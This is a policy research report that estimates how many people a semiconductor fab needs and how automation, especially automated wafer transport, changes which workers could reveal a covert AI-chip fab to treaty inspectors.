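# Fab Automation and the Detection of Secret Chip Production Through People

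## What does a chip fab do, and why would anyone count the people in it?

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Few factories cost more. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) estimates that a modern fab costs about $10 billion and takes three years to build. Fabs need operators, technicians and engineers to run them, and for decades their owners have automated part of this work, mostly to save money and avoid mistakes. This automation also matters for arms control. Governments may one day agree to limit the development of artificial intelligence, and they would struggle to enforce a limit without knowing where advanced chips come from. A state that broke the agreement by building a secret fab would depend on the people inside it to keep quiet, so a fab that needs fewer people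 may be easier to keep secret. How much easier depends on what those people do and what they know.

### From wafer to chip

A chip is a circuit of transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches, connected by layers of metal wiring above them. The fab builds chips layer by layer on a wafer, usually 300 millimetres across for advanced chips. It treats the whole wafer at once, so one trip through the factory yields dozens or hundreds of identical chips.

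Each layer takes a series of steps, and each step has its own machine, or tool. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film of material. Another tool spreads a light-sensitive chemical, photoresist, over the film. A lithography scanner then shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer like a stencil. Developing the photoresist leaves gaps in it that follow the pattern. An etcher removes the film beneath the gaps, and a cleaning tool washes off the remaining photoresist. Between these steps, other tools implant impurities that change how well the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat, and measure film thickness, line width and stray particles. Then the wafer goes back for the next layer. The fab makes the transistors first, then the wiring, and finally a protective coating. The whole process takes hundreds of steps. A different plant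 usually cuts the wafer into chips, tests them and packages them.

*Semiconductor Fabs II* (2025), a guide whose author has worked in a few older fabs, gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days for each mask layer, so a chip with 60 mask layers would spend two to three months in the fab. An extra half hour at each of 300 steps would add about a week.

The usual measure of a fab's size is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production each month. This report's reference case, the model fab, is a small fab for advanced logic chips (which compute, unlike memory chips) with 5,000 wafer starts per month. Each wafer takes two to three months to finish, so the model fab would hold 10,000 to 15,000 unfinished wafers at any moment. Wafers travel in lots of 25, which makes 400 to 600 lots at different points in the production sequence. A central program, the manufacturing execution system,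 tracks each lot, storing its device name, completed steps and remaining steps.

A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so fabs make chips in clean rooms with filtered air. Some chips still fail. The share that work is called the yield, and it can be low even in a fab with the right tools. Grunewald and Phenicie cite reports from 2022, when Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that dominates advanced chipmaking, began mass production of 3-nanometre chips (the number no longer measures anything on the chip). Samsung's yield was 10 to 20% at first, while TSMC's was 60 to 80%. Samsung had also switched to a new kind of transistor, so skill may not explain the whole gap.

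Engineers raise the yield by refining recipes, the settings of time, gas flow, temperature and power that a tool uses for one step. They also deal with excursions, in which the process unexpectedly leaves its normal range and damages wafers until someone finds the cause. Much of this work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and that nobody has fully written down. Grunewald and Phenicie count tacit knowledge among the key inputs to a national chip industry.

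### Who works in a fab, and what each can know

Grunewald and Phenicie describe wafer fabrication as almost fully automated, but fabs still employ people. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) divides the technical staff into two groups. Operators and technicians, who mostly have less than a four-year degree, run and maintain the line. Scientists and engineers design, refine and troubleshoot the process, and make up 39% of the American fabrication workforce. Firms surveyed by the US government in 2023 said that an engineer new to the industry typically needs one to two years of additional training.

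A finer division of staff by job is more useful for learning about a fab from them, because each job gives access to different facts. Operators attend to the tools, respond to alarms and handle whatever the transport system does not. They see lot numbers and device names, though a device name can be a code that means nothing outside the building. They could say that a fab exists, where it is and roughly how busy it is. Maintenance technicians, who clean and repair the tools, also know their makers, their models and how many there are. A specialist could use that information to estimate how advanced the chips can be, since the finest layers need particular scanners.

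Process engineers each look after one step or a family of steps, such as etching one kind of film, and know the dimensions that step has to hit, which indicate the chip's generation. Equipment engineers keep all the tools of one type performing alike, and tend to know the tools better than the product. Yield engineers compare defects and electrical tests with the chip's layout to find out why some chips fail, so they know its size and how its parts are arranged. They are probably the people best able to tell that a chip is an AI processor, but even they would lack some of the evidence. The notes to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty on AI, mention two distinguishing features of today's AI chips, a large amount of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The circuits are on the wafer, but the memory is added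 only at the packaging stage.

Automation staff maintain the manufacturing execution system and the software around it. They need to know little about the chemistry, but they can look up every product, its full sequence of steps and the number of wafers started. Industrial engineers, who work out what mix of products the fab can run, see similar totals. Facilities staff supply power, purified water and gases, and can judge the fab's size far better than its purpose. Field service engineers work for the tool makers, not the fab, and install, repair and tune tools at the customer's site. They know how a tool is set up and where it stands, and they return to their own employer after the job, often in another country.

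Most of these people could work for years without learning whether their government had declared the fab to anyone.

### Why an agreement on AI would have to account for every fab

Proposals for international limits on AI mostly target chips, because data and algorithms are easy to copy. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that computing hardware is physical, governments can withhold it, inspectors can measure it, and only a small number of companies have much of it.

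*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises inspectors to follow chips from the factory rather than search for the data centres that house them. A cluster of 5,000 chips needs about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide it. Fabs are much scarcer, and they estimate that AI chip production needs fewer than 20.

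Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that if all new chips enter monitored facilities, inspectors have to look for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Every later check then relies on that first count. A covert fab is one that a state runs without declaring it, in breach of an agreement. Its chips would never enter the count, so inspectors would have to keep searching for hidden chips indefinitely.

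Even a small covert fab could matter. A 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 60 chips of the largest size, about 800 square millimetres each. If half of them worked, the model fab would make some 150,000 processors a month, though these would still need memory and packaging before anyone could use them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022. If the model fab's chips were that good, it would make enough to fill the largest of these data centres in under a month, and it would keep producing. AI chips last only a few years, according to the notes to If Anyone Builds It, but the capacity to make them lasts much longer, so the draft treaty is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips.

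Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips in the coming years, because it would have to be too large and too complex. The supply chain supports their view, since a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet scanners that the most advanced chips require. But they expect secrecy to become easier as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a violation, because a smaller and simpler fab would then be enough. Their argument about fabs is brief, and they don't estimate how small a fab would have to be for secrecy to become practical. They also expect hidden data centres to become undetectable sooner than hidden fabs. Covert fabs are therefore more a concern for the next decade than for this one, and the concern grows if less advanced chips turn out to be good enough. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, already makes an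 AI processor on an older, 7-nanometre-class process, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole*.

### What a human source adds

A search for a covert fab would begin with what outsiders can observe. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests looking for construction and for undeclared purchases of chipmaking machines and materials. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds satellite images in visible and infrared light, customs and financial records, and electricity data, the last mainly with data centres in mind. These methods are good at revealing a large industrial site but much weaker at showing what it makes. A satellite image may show heavy cooling equipment, and a power record may show a load that hardly varies between day and night, but the same is true of many lawful plants.

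Trade records also have a gap. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, describes two neighboring SMIC fabs connected by a bridge, with an overhead track that can carry wafers between them. American export rules treat the fabs as separate sites. One is restricted because it makes advanced chips, while the other may import certain tools because it officially runs only older processes. SemiAnalysis is convinced that the two work as one fab, mainly because of the bridge. Import records can't settle the question because they don't show what happens after the tools are delivered. An operator who had seen wafer lots cross the bridge could settle it, as could an automation engineer with access to the lot histories.

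A human source is anyone with direct knowledge who shares it with an outsider, whether a recruited agent of an intelligence service, a defector who has left the country or a whistleblower who comes forward unasked. Wasil and colleagues include contractors and local residents, as well as employees, among the possible whistleblowers. Nuclear inspection already uses tips in this way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recounts how inspectors looking for undeclared nuclear sites receive tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies as well as satellites, and then investigate the suspect site. A tip doesn't have to prove a violation, but it must be specific enough for inspectors to know where to go. Recent proposals for AI agreements, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier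 AI Research* (2026), provide for interviews and whistleblowers for similar reasons. People can be mistaken or lie, so an account is stronger evidence when an image or an invoice supports it.

### Fewer people, or people who know less

Several kinds of automation can do parts of these jobs. Automated material handling uses overhead vehicles, stores and software to move wafers between tools without people. Run-to-run control is software that adjusts a recipe after each wafer or batch to cancel drift. Fault detection software reads a tool's sensors and stops the tool or raises an alarm when the readings look abnormal. Tool makers can also diagnose some faults over a network instead of sending an engineer. A fab that used all of this so fully that almost nobody worked on the production floor would be a lights-out fab.

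These changes can reduce the number of people who know about a fab, how much each of them has to know, or both. As an invented example, suppose the model fab employed 1,000 people and only 100 of them, all engineers, could say what it made. Removing 400 operators would cut the workforce by 40% and leave fewer people who could reveal that the fab exists, but all 100 engineers who could reveal its purpose would remain. If software instead let 50 engineers do the work of the 100, the workforce would fall by only 5%, but half as many people could identify the product.

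A smaller workforce gives an intelligence service fewer people to approach and fewer who might come forward on their own. If the workforce stays the same size but each worker knows less, as many people as before may talk, but their reports will be vaguer, and a vague report of a busy building with a clean room fits many legitimate factories. Automation could also make detection easier. An automation engineer who looks after the software for the whole fab knows more about the fab than any operator did, and one account from that engineer could be as useful as dozens of partial ones. Some work also moves out of the building. A service engineer who reads a tool's data from an office abroad is no longer in the clean room but still knows about the tool, and may live beyond the reach of the state that runs the fab.

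## How many people does it take to run a fab today?

Chipmakers seldom publish how many people work at a single operating fab. They announce the planned jobs and capacity of new fabs, and their annual reports give totals for the whole company. Dividing the number of employees by the number of wafers a site can start each month gives a ratio for comparing firms of different sizes. This ratio is a reasonable guide to staffing at big commercial fabs, but it is a poor guide for a fab small enough to hide.

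### Employees per 1,000 wafer starts per month

Comparing staffing between firms requires counting their wafers at the same size. Many older fabs use 200-millimetre (8-inch) wafers, while newer ones use 300-millimetre (12-inch) wafers. The larger wafer has (300/200)² = 2.25 times the area, and SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) uses the same factor to convert between them. SMIC states its capacity in 8-inch wafers, and its co-chief executive put it at 1.059 million a month at the end of 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce. That is equivalent to about 471,000 12-inch wafers. Morningstar's *Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp* gives SMIC 19,952 employees on the same date, or 42 per 1,000 12-inch wafers a month. Without the conversion, the figure would be 19, which would understate SMIC's staffing by more than half.

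The other two companies in the table already count in 12-inch equivalents. TSMC had capacity for more than 17 million wafers in 2025, about 1.4 million a month. UMC (2026), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker that mostly makes less advanced chips, reports more than 400,000 a month.

Three planned sites have published figures for both jobs and capacity. TSMC's *ESMC Breaks Ground on Dresden Fab* covers a joint venture in Germany, and TSMC's *JASM Set to Expand in Kumamoto Japan* covers two neighbouring fabs owned by a Japanese subsidiary. *UMC unveils new fab expansion in Singapore*, from Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), describes a new building beside a fab that UMC already runs. TSMC's Arizona site is left out because the annual report includes its capacity only in the company total.

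| Site or company | Capacity, 12-inch wafers a month | Employees | Employees per 1,000 wafers a month | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMC Singapore, first phase (planned) | 30,000 | about 700 | 23 | EDB |
| JASM Kumamoto, both fabs (planned) | more than 100,000 | more than 3,400 | 34 | TSMC |
| SMIC, whole company | 471,000 | 19,952 | 42 | TrendForce, Morningstar |
| ESMC Dresden (planned) | 40,000 | about 2,000 | 50 | TSMC |
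| UMC, whole company | more than 400,000 | 20,000 | 50 | UMC |
| TSMC, whole company | about 1,417,000 | 90,557 | 64 | TSMC, TSMC |

These ratios assume that every site runs at full capacity. TSMC shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), and its ratio based on those shipments is 72.

### What distorts the ratios

TSMC has the highest ratio in the table, but its fabs are not necessarily the most heavily staffed. Its 90,557 employees include people who develop future processes, make photomasks, package finished chips and help customers with their designs. Some work at sites that don't yet produce anything, such as the second Arizona fab, where TSMC is still installing equipment. SMIC reports that 2,403 of its employees, or 12%, do research. Without them, its ratio falls from 42 to 37.

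New overseas fabs employ fewer people than they would need on their own. Dresden and Kumamoto will run processes that TSMC developed mostly in Taiwan, so their staff don't have to invent the recipes and can ask colleagues for help when one fails. A covert fab would need similar help. A state that also ran declared fabs could borrow engineers from them, but those engineers would then know something about the covert fab.

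Payrolls also leave out people who work at a fab but are employed by another company. TSMC used more than 1,800 outside security staff in 2025, but counting them would add only about 1.3 people per 1,000 wafers a month. Leaving out field service engineers, some of whom spend years at one customer's fab, probably matters more. To an intelligence service looking for a secret fab, these engineers are as important as employees.

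The product mix also affects staffing. TSMC made 12,682 different products with 305 technologies in 2025, an average of only about 1,200 wafers per product. Each product needs its own masks, planning and yield work. A covert fab with one or two products would avoid most of this, so TSMC's ratio overstates the staff such a fab would need. But a covert fab making the best AI processors would need more labour per wafer than Dresden, which will make chips of the 28- to 12-nanometre generations in far fewer steps. A wafer with twice as many mask layers goes through the tools roughly twice as often, so it takes about twice the work.

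Plans can also change. UMC planned to make 30,000 wafers a month with about 700 jobs in its first phase in Singapore. Focus Taiwan, a news service, quoted UMC's finance chief in 2026 as saying that the Singapore site produced 12,000 to 13,000 a month and would grow to 18,000. He was presumably talking about the new building, since the older fab beside it is much larger. If UMC has already hired all 700 people, it has about 56 people per 1,000 monthly wafers instead of the planned 23. The Kumamoto plan has changed too. The original announcement listed processes down to 6 nanometres, but TSMC's latest annual report adds 3-nanometre chips, which take more work per wafer.

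TSMC's figures for successive years avoid some of these problems, because the company counts in much the same way each year. Between 2024 and 2025 its wafer shipments rose by 16% and its workforce by 8%. The number of technicians rose by only 2%, while the number of what TSMC calls professionals, including engineers, rose by 10%. Fuller use of existing tools probably explains part of the gap between output and workforce growth, and research hiring explains some of the growth in engineers. Still, TSMC raised its output with very few extra technicians, and most of the people it added were of the kind who understand what a fab makes.

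### Why a small fab still needs a large crew

Some jobs in a fab must be staffed day and night. A week has 168 hours and a normal working week has 40, so each of these posts takes 168/40 = 4.2 people. If every worker misses six weeks a year for holidays, illness and training, the number rises to 4.2 × 52/46, or about 4.7, which the estimates below round up to five. This assumes ordinary commercial practice. A state that imposed longer hours could manage with fewer people, so inspectors shouldn't treat five as a rule.

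A fab needs the same number of people in the control room at night whether it starts 500 wafers a month or 50,000. Similarly, halving output may halve the number of etching tools, but the fab still has to keep at least one tool of every type and someone who understands it.

A simple model of fab staffing is N = F + vW, where N is the number of employees, W is wafer starts per month in thousands, F is the fixed crew needed at any output, and v is the number of people needed for each additional 1,000 wafers per month. Dresden (2,000 people for 40,000 wafers per month) and Kumamoto (3,400 for 100,000) fit the equation if v is about 23 and F is about 1,070. UMC's Singapore expansion, which can use the fixed crew of the fab next door, also works out to 23 people per 1,000 wafers.

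That match is partly luck, because the figures are rounded plans for different processes and a line can be drawn through any two points. Kumamoto is also evidence against large savings from sharing a site. According to TechNode's *TSMC begins construction of Kumamoto second fab with $13.9 billion investment* (2025), the second fab will create 1,700 jobs, half the site's total. It needs about as many people as the first, although its more advanced process may account for that. The fixed crew clearly exists, but we can't determine its size from these announcements.

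### A crew for the model fab

The OECD's *The chip landscape* puts the average capacity of fabs that make advanced logic chips at 72,000 8-inch wafers a month, equivalent to 32,000 12-inch wafers. The model fab, at 5,000 12-inch wafers a month, is less than a sixth of that size, so the ratios in the table are unreliable for it. They imply 120 to 320 employees, while the equation above gives nearly 1,200. Counting the posts should narrow this range.

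The staffing estimate starts with the number of tools. Suppose that each wafer goes through 800 steps, including cleaning and measurement, and that an average tool handles 25 wafers an hour after allowing for repairs and idle time. A month has about 720 hours, so a fab processing 5,000 wafers a month needs 5,000 × 800 / (720 × 25), or about 220 tools. Spares for steps where a breakdown would otherwise stop the line bring the total to about 250. Suppose also that there are 50 types of tool and that the fab divides its engineers among eight areas, such as lithography, etching and polishing. The numbers in the table below are all estimates made for this report, not data from a real fab.

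| Group | Basis of the estimate | People |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 10 posts, day and night | 50 |
| Maintenance technicians | 25 posts, one for every 10 tools | 125 |
| Engineers on shift | 8 posts, one for each area | 40 |
| Shift managers and control room | 3 posts | 15 |
| Automation staff on shift | 2 posts | 10 |
| Technicians for power, water, gases and chemicals | 6 posts | 30 |
| Equipment engineers | 2 for each tool type | 100 |
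| Process engineers | 10 for each area | 80 |
| Yield engineers and laboratory staff | day work | 40 |
| Integration engineers, who make the steps work together | day work | 30 |
| Automation and software staff | day work | 25 |
| Planning, industrial engineering and purchasing | day work | 30 |
| Facilities engineers | day work | 20 |
| Quality, safety and training | day work | 20 |
| Managers and administrators | day work | 35 |
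| **Total** | | **650** |

With 650 employees, the model fab would have 130 people per 1,000 wafers a month, twice TSMC's ratio. Engineers make up a little over half of the staff, and operators and technicians about a third. At TSMC, professionals are 49% of the workforce and technicians 28%, so this split is plausible. The total is much less certain. If each maintenance technician covered twice as many tools, the fab would need about 60 fewer people, while a fab that had to develop its own process could need 200 more engineers. A range of 450 to 1,000 employees seems fair, which puts the 1,000 in the earlier example at the top end.

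The estimate covers only the fab's own employees, not guards, resident field service engineers, builders, suppliers or the people who package the chips.

### How little output could matter

A violation might require far fewer chips than the 150,000 a month that the model fab could make. That figure rests on a rough count of 60 chips per wafer, which the size of a real processor bears out. The main die of Nvidia's H100, the part that does the computing, measures 814 square millimetres. A common formula for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

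πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second removes the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer the result is 87 − 23, or about 63. Some space goes to test patterns and the gaps between dies, so 60 is a fair working number.

If half the chips work, as before, making 100,000 working chips a year takes about 3,300 wafers, or 280 a month. That is less than 6% of the model fab's output, and it would be enough each year to fill a hidden data centre of the largest size that Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out.

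The yield is the weakest assumption in this calculation. In the simplest model, the chance that a die has no defects is e^(−AD), where A is its area and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A yield of 50% on a die of 8.14 square centimetres requires a D of about 0.085, which is very good even for an established fab. With D at 0.2, the yield falls to about 20% and the fab would need around 700 wafers a month. With a yield of 10%, it would need about 1,400. Designers can recover some of the loss by switching off a damaged part of a chip and using the rest, but the formula doesn't account for this.

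Engineers at a fab this small would also learn slowly, because 280 wafers a month, or about 11 lots, would give them few chances to experiment. A new covert fab would therefore probably have to start considerably more wafers to reach 100,000 working chips in a year. Even 1,400 wafers a month is only a little over a quarter of the model fab's capacity.

The workforce does not shrink nearly as much. About a dozen tools could handle 280 wafers a month, but the process uses 50 types of tool, so the fab needs at least 50, most of them idle for much of the day. By the same reasoning as before, it would need about 18 posts filled day and night, which takes 90 people. It would also need an equipment engineer for each tool type (50), five process engineers for each area (40), about 45 yield and integration engineers, and perhaps 60 people for software, planning, facilities, safety and management.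 The total is about 285.

Cutting output by 94% therefore cuts the crew by only a little over half. The new ratio is about 1,000 employees per 1,000 wafers a month, some 16 times TSMC's. The figure of 285 is also an estimate, not a hard minimum. Commercial fabs run all night because idle tools cost money, and a state that cared less about cost could save staff by doing more of the work by day. Putting one engineer in charge of several process areas would also save staff, but repairs would be slower and yields lower. A fab without experienced staff, however, might need more people.

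Estimates of how many people could reveal a covert fab should therefore start from this minimum crew, not from the number of wafers. Applying Dresden's ratio of 50 people per thousand monthly wafers to a fab making 280 wafers a month gives a workforce of 14. Keeping a post filled day and night takes five people, so 14 could not cover even three posts, and there would be no engineers.

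## What work has automated wafer transport taken over?

The estimate of 650 people for the model fab includes only 50 operators because it assumes that machines carry the wafers. In older fabs, people carried them. At IBM's fabs for 200-millimetre wafers, according to Automation World's *Making Every Chip Count* (2005), employees scanned a bar code to identify the lot in a container, then walked it to the next tool. IBM's 300-millimetre fab in East Fishkill, New York, which opened in 2002, used an overhead monorail instead. Large new fabs still move wafers in much the same way.

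### One carrier's trip

Each lot travels in a sealed plastic carrier with a door at the front, called a FOUP (front-opening unified pod). When a carrier leaves an etcher, the manufacturing execution system looks up the lot's next step, such as cleaning. Several tools may be able to do that step, and other lots may be waiting for them, so a second program matches lots to tools. This is dispatching, which *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) defines as selecting the next job for an available tool in real time. At East Fishkill, the dispatching software also took account of customers' orders and deadlines.

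Another program, the material control system, turns the request into transport commands. In most large fabs, these go to vehicles with hoists that hang from a ceiling track. One controller assigns a vehicle to the job, and another chooses its branch at each junction. *Trajectory-Initialized Neural Double Q-Routing for Large-Scale Overhead Hoist Transport Systems* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated a track with 608 destinations and one to two transport jobs a second. Sending each vehicle by the shortest route gave the fastest deliveries with 100 vehicles, but with 150 or 200, congestion mattered more and a neural network that learned to avoid it did better.

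The vehicle lowers the carrier onto a shelf at the front of the tool. At East Fishkill, the tool identified the carrier by its radio tag and downloaded the recipe for the wafers inside. A robot arm then takes the wafers out one by one. When the wafers are finished, the tool sends its measurements to the database, and the carrier leaves for another tool or for an automated storage unit called a stocker. People at East Fishkill could touch a wafer only when it entered its carrier at the start, when it left at the end, or when a tool failed, according to eWeek's *IBMs Chip Plant Elevates Automation* (2005).

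Operators once did nearly all of this work. Appleyard (1997), in *The Role of Skill Upgrading in Manufacturing Performance*, compared a Japanese and an American fab from a sample of fifteen. In the American fab, operators moved most of the wafers and entered most of the recipes by hand. In the Japanese fab, machines moved wafers between areas, and most recipes downloaded automatically once an operator had scanned bar codes for the lot, the tool and the operator. In each area an experienced operator, the "leader", decided which lot to process next. Automation has therefore taken over decisions about lot order as well as the carrying of wafers, though Robinson notes in *Cycle Time Improvement for 300mm Fabs* that operators in less automated fabs still have some freedom to choose the next lot.

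### Why the change came with larger wafers

Automation took over carrier handling mainly because of weight. Semiconductor Digest's *New tools and fabs demand 300mm automation optimization* explains that the industry settled on 25 wafers per carrier, and a full carrier is too heavy for operators to load by hand. A carrier for 10 to 13 wafers would have been light enough.

Mistakes were also more expensive, because a full carrier at East Fishkill could hold chips worth $2 million and one wrong step could ruin them all. IBM said employees in its older fabs occasionally took containers to the wrong tool, but it gave no error rate. One of its engineering managers told eWeek that the key was "getting the people out of the process" and put the cost of fully automating a fab at $100 million or more.

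People also shed particles. In Semiconductor Digest's *Automation or Not*, an engineer at the disk drive maker Seagate describes removing people from the clean room as a major part of keeping it clean. This is probably a weaker reason to automate a 300-millimetre fab, where the wafers are always inside a sealed carrier or a tool.

Fabs still needed operators when they first moved to larger wafers. *Effects of Metrology Load Port Buffering in Automated 300mm Factories* (Wright, Shopbell and colleagues, 2002) reports that the first 300-millimetre fabs automated only the trips between bays, the aisles in which tools stand. People still pushed carts inside each bay, and the paper puts productivity at about the level of a 200-millimetre fab. The big change came when vehicles could reach each tool.

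Wafer size is now a poor guide to how automated a fab is. Robinson quotes Marc Engel, the head of an automation company, who says more and more new 200-millimetre fabs use overhead vehicles or mobile robots. In older fabs, workers still move wafer containers on manual carts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, plans to put more than 100 humanoid robots in its older fabs over the next few years. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* describes a demonstration in which the robot loaded a wafer carrier into a tool, a job that hoists do in newer fabs.

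### How many jobs it saves

Most published figures come from companies with an interest in promoting their products or themselves. IBM said that East Fishkill needed fewer employees than it otherwise would have, but not how many fewer. TSMC says that its systems for unpacking and packing wafers, installed across its fabs in Taiwan by January 2022, save 13 million manual tasks a year. If each task took a minute, that would equal about 120 full-time jobs, a tiny share of the company's workforce.

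Applied Materials, which sells dispatching software, reports that one customer had a "5–15% increase in cycle time and plant capacity" while starting up a fab. Cycle time is how long a wafer takes to get through the fab, and shorter is better, so the company presumably means that it fell. Applied Materials doesn't name the customer or give a starting figure.

There is little independent evidence, and it is old. Appleyard's Japanese fab consistently ranked at the top of her sample on five measures, including cycle time and output per worker, while the less automated American fab was in the bottom half. But the American fab was also reorganising its staff, introducing new processes and changing its wafer size, and she attributes at least part of the gap to these changes. Wright and colleagues simulated a fab with 20,000 wafer starts a month and found a cycle time of 15.9 days when vehicles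 could travel directly between tools, against 17.2 days when every carrier had to stop at a stocker. Both versions were fully automated, so the difference does not show how much time automation saves over carrying wafers by hand.

*Automation Components of Labor Content and Cycle Time* (1998), a study of Intel's 200-millimetre fabs, notes that newer processes needed more direct staff per wafer start even as Intel added automation. More steps per wafer could explain this, in which case staffing would have risen even more without automation.

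No fab has published a count of its operators before and after automating transport, so this estimate uses the model fab. Its 5,000 wafers a month make 200 lots, and each lot goes through 800 steps. That is 160,000 trips a month, or about 220 an hour. If a worker needed five minutes to fetch a carrier, take it to the tool, scan it and load it, 18 or 19 people would be moving carriers at any moment. With five employees for each post, the fab would need about 90 people for this work. It would need 740 people in total without automated transport, so the vehicles remove roughly one job in eight. The five minutes is a guess. Carts that hold several lots would lower the estimate, and long walks between tools would raise it.

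By the same calculation, the smallest fab considered earlier, which starts 280 wafers a month, would need only about 12 trips an hour, which one person could manage. Automated transport would reduce its staff of 285 by about five. Overhead vehicles therefore mainly cut the staff that grows with output, and hardly affect the fixed crew.

### Fabs that ran with the lights out

Claims of fabs without people go back at least twenty years. Automation World reported that IBM's East Fishkill line ran continuously, even when unattended, and an IBM engineer called it the first fully automated chip line in the world. But eWeek reported in the same year that the plant had run two 12-hour shifts every day since it opened. The line may have been able to run unattended for a while, but IBM staffed it around the clock.

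Burda, Colwill and Liang (2004), three IBM engineers at the plant, explained one reason for this in *Touchless 300 mm fab production in the modern business environment*. They wrote that the software worked especially well with large volumes of qualified products on qualified tools, meaning those the fab had already tested and approved. New products, new tools, routine process checks and development work all took a great deal of planning, which they attributed to two groups. The route-build team defined everything the software would control or monitor, including each product's sequence of steps. The factory systems integrators then set up the software to run the fab that way.

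The number of carriers gives an idea of how much of this other work there was. East Fishkill could start 525 wafers a day, and each took about a month to finish, so the fab would have had around 16,000 production wafers in progress, enough to fill about 630 carriers. Yet IBM had 5,000 to 6,000 carriers in circulation. Some were probably empty or partly full, but many must have held test wafers and development lots.

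Semiconductor Engineering reports that ASE, a Taiwanese company, had 25 lights-out factories by 2021, though these package and test chips and are not wafer fabs. ASE had also trained more than 600 automation engineers, about 24 for each factory. In the same article, Mark da Silva of SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, calls a factory that operates in the dark unrealistic. He prefers to call a factory fully automated if it can run without intervention "for a period of time". Won Lee of Amkor, another packaging company, adds that people may still oversee the control systems, maintain the equipment and check quality even if the production floor is empty.

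A highly automated fab can still employ many people, as Infineon's site in Dresden shows. According to City of Dresden's *Semiconductor technology 4.0* (2022), the company has automated 92% of its processes there and uses more than 200 robots, about half of them to supply tools with wafers or collect finished ones. The site still had about 2,000 staff. The city doesn't say how Infineon calculated the 92%, which could refer to anything from production steps to software transactions. Infineon (2026) announced 1,000 new jobs when it opened another fab in Dresden this year.

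### What still needs hands

Overhead tracks can also fail in ways that staff must fix quickly. Andy Beers, a consultant quoted by Robinson, says that a backup of a few minutes can lead to hours of lost productivity while staff clear the queue. Robinson compares the track to a tool the fab has only one of, because its failure can delay every lot. Delays can also harm wafers that must start their next step within a set time. *Learning-Assisted Congestion-Aware Route Scheduling for Semiconductor Fab Material Control Systems* (2026), which deals with display fabs, finds that a small share of very late deliveries causes disproportionate disruption. So even a fab with few routine tasks for operators needs someone on every shift who can free a stuck vehicle or recover a carrier.

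Technicians also run test wafers through a tool after cleaning or repairing it, to check that it is ready for production. Vehicles can carry these wafers, but someone has to plan the test and judge unusual results. Engineers split lots to try different settings on different wafers, then merge them again. Carriker (2004), writing about Intel's 300-millimetre fabs, identified splitting, merging and one-off processing as problems for developing new processes in a highly automated plant. A covert fab would face many of these problems in its first years, while it was still testing tools and changing recipes.

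People still handle many of a fab's supplies. Pipes deliver gases and bulk chemicals, but photoresist often comes in bottles that technicians replace, and spare parts come in boxes of every size. Overhead vehicles carry standard wafer carriers and cannot handle most of these items. Until recently, TSMC's staff also unpacked new wafers in the clean room. The company spent years automating the work, partly because 21 suppliers packed their wafers differently. Its machines now unpack successfully 99% of the time, and people deal with the failures. TSMC's *An Admired Employer* dates the company's first automated wafer warehouse to early 2020.

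According to Tom's Hardware, people in modern fabs still move materials between floors and unpack products. Robots may take over some of these jobs. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, will start testing the humanoid robot Atlas in early 2027, but *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the company has not yet identified suitable tasks for it.

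### One track, two buildings

Automated transport can also join separate buildings, like the two SMIC fabs connected by a bridge. Such a link is not suspicious in itself, since TSMC's *Intelligent Operations* says the company's transport system connects several of its largest fabs.

In December 2024, soon after SemiAnalysis described SMIC's bridge, the US Bureau of Industry and Security changed its guidance to exporters. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), a building's physical connection to a fab that makes advanced chips is now a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Unless the bureau issues an opinion that settles the matter, the rules count both buildings as one facility. Inspectors under an AI agreement would have good reason to do the same, and to ask for access to the records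 and staff of both buildings.

The bridge also changes who can report a transfer. If two buildings have no track between them, someone has to take the wafers across, and that person knows that the buildings share work. With a track, wafer carriers from next door arrive the same way as those from the next bay. An operator who watched one cross the bridge would see a plastic box with a radio tag that only an electronic reader can identify. The fab in the *Event-Driven* study has interconnected buildings and uses both automated and manual transport.

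### What the people who carried wafers knew

Automated transport mainly replaced operators who carried lots, loaded tools and chose which lot to run next. They handled the product all day but learned little about it. In Appleyard's Japanese fab, operators recorded each lot's identity, some measurements and the state of the tool every 15 minutes, but they rarely looked at the charts that showed whether the process was under control. When a reading went out of range, the screen changed colour and listed the actions to take. Such an operator could have confirmed that the fab existed and was busy, but could not have said what it made.

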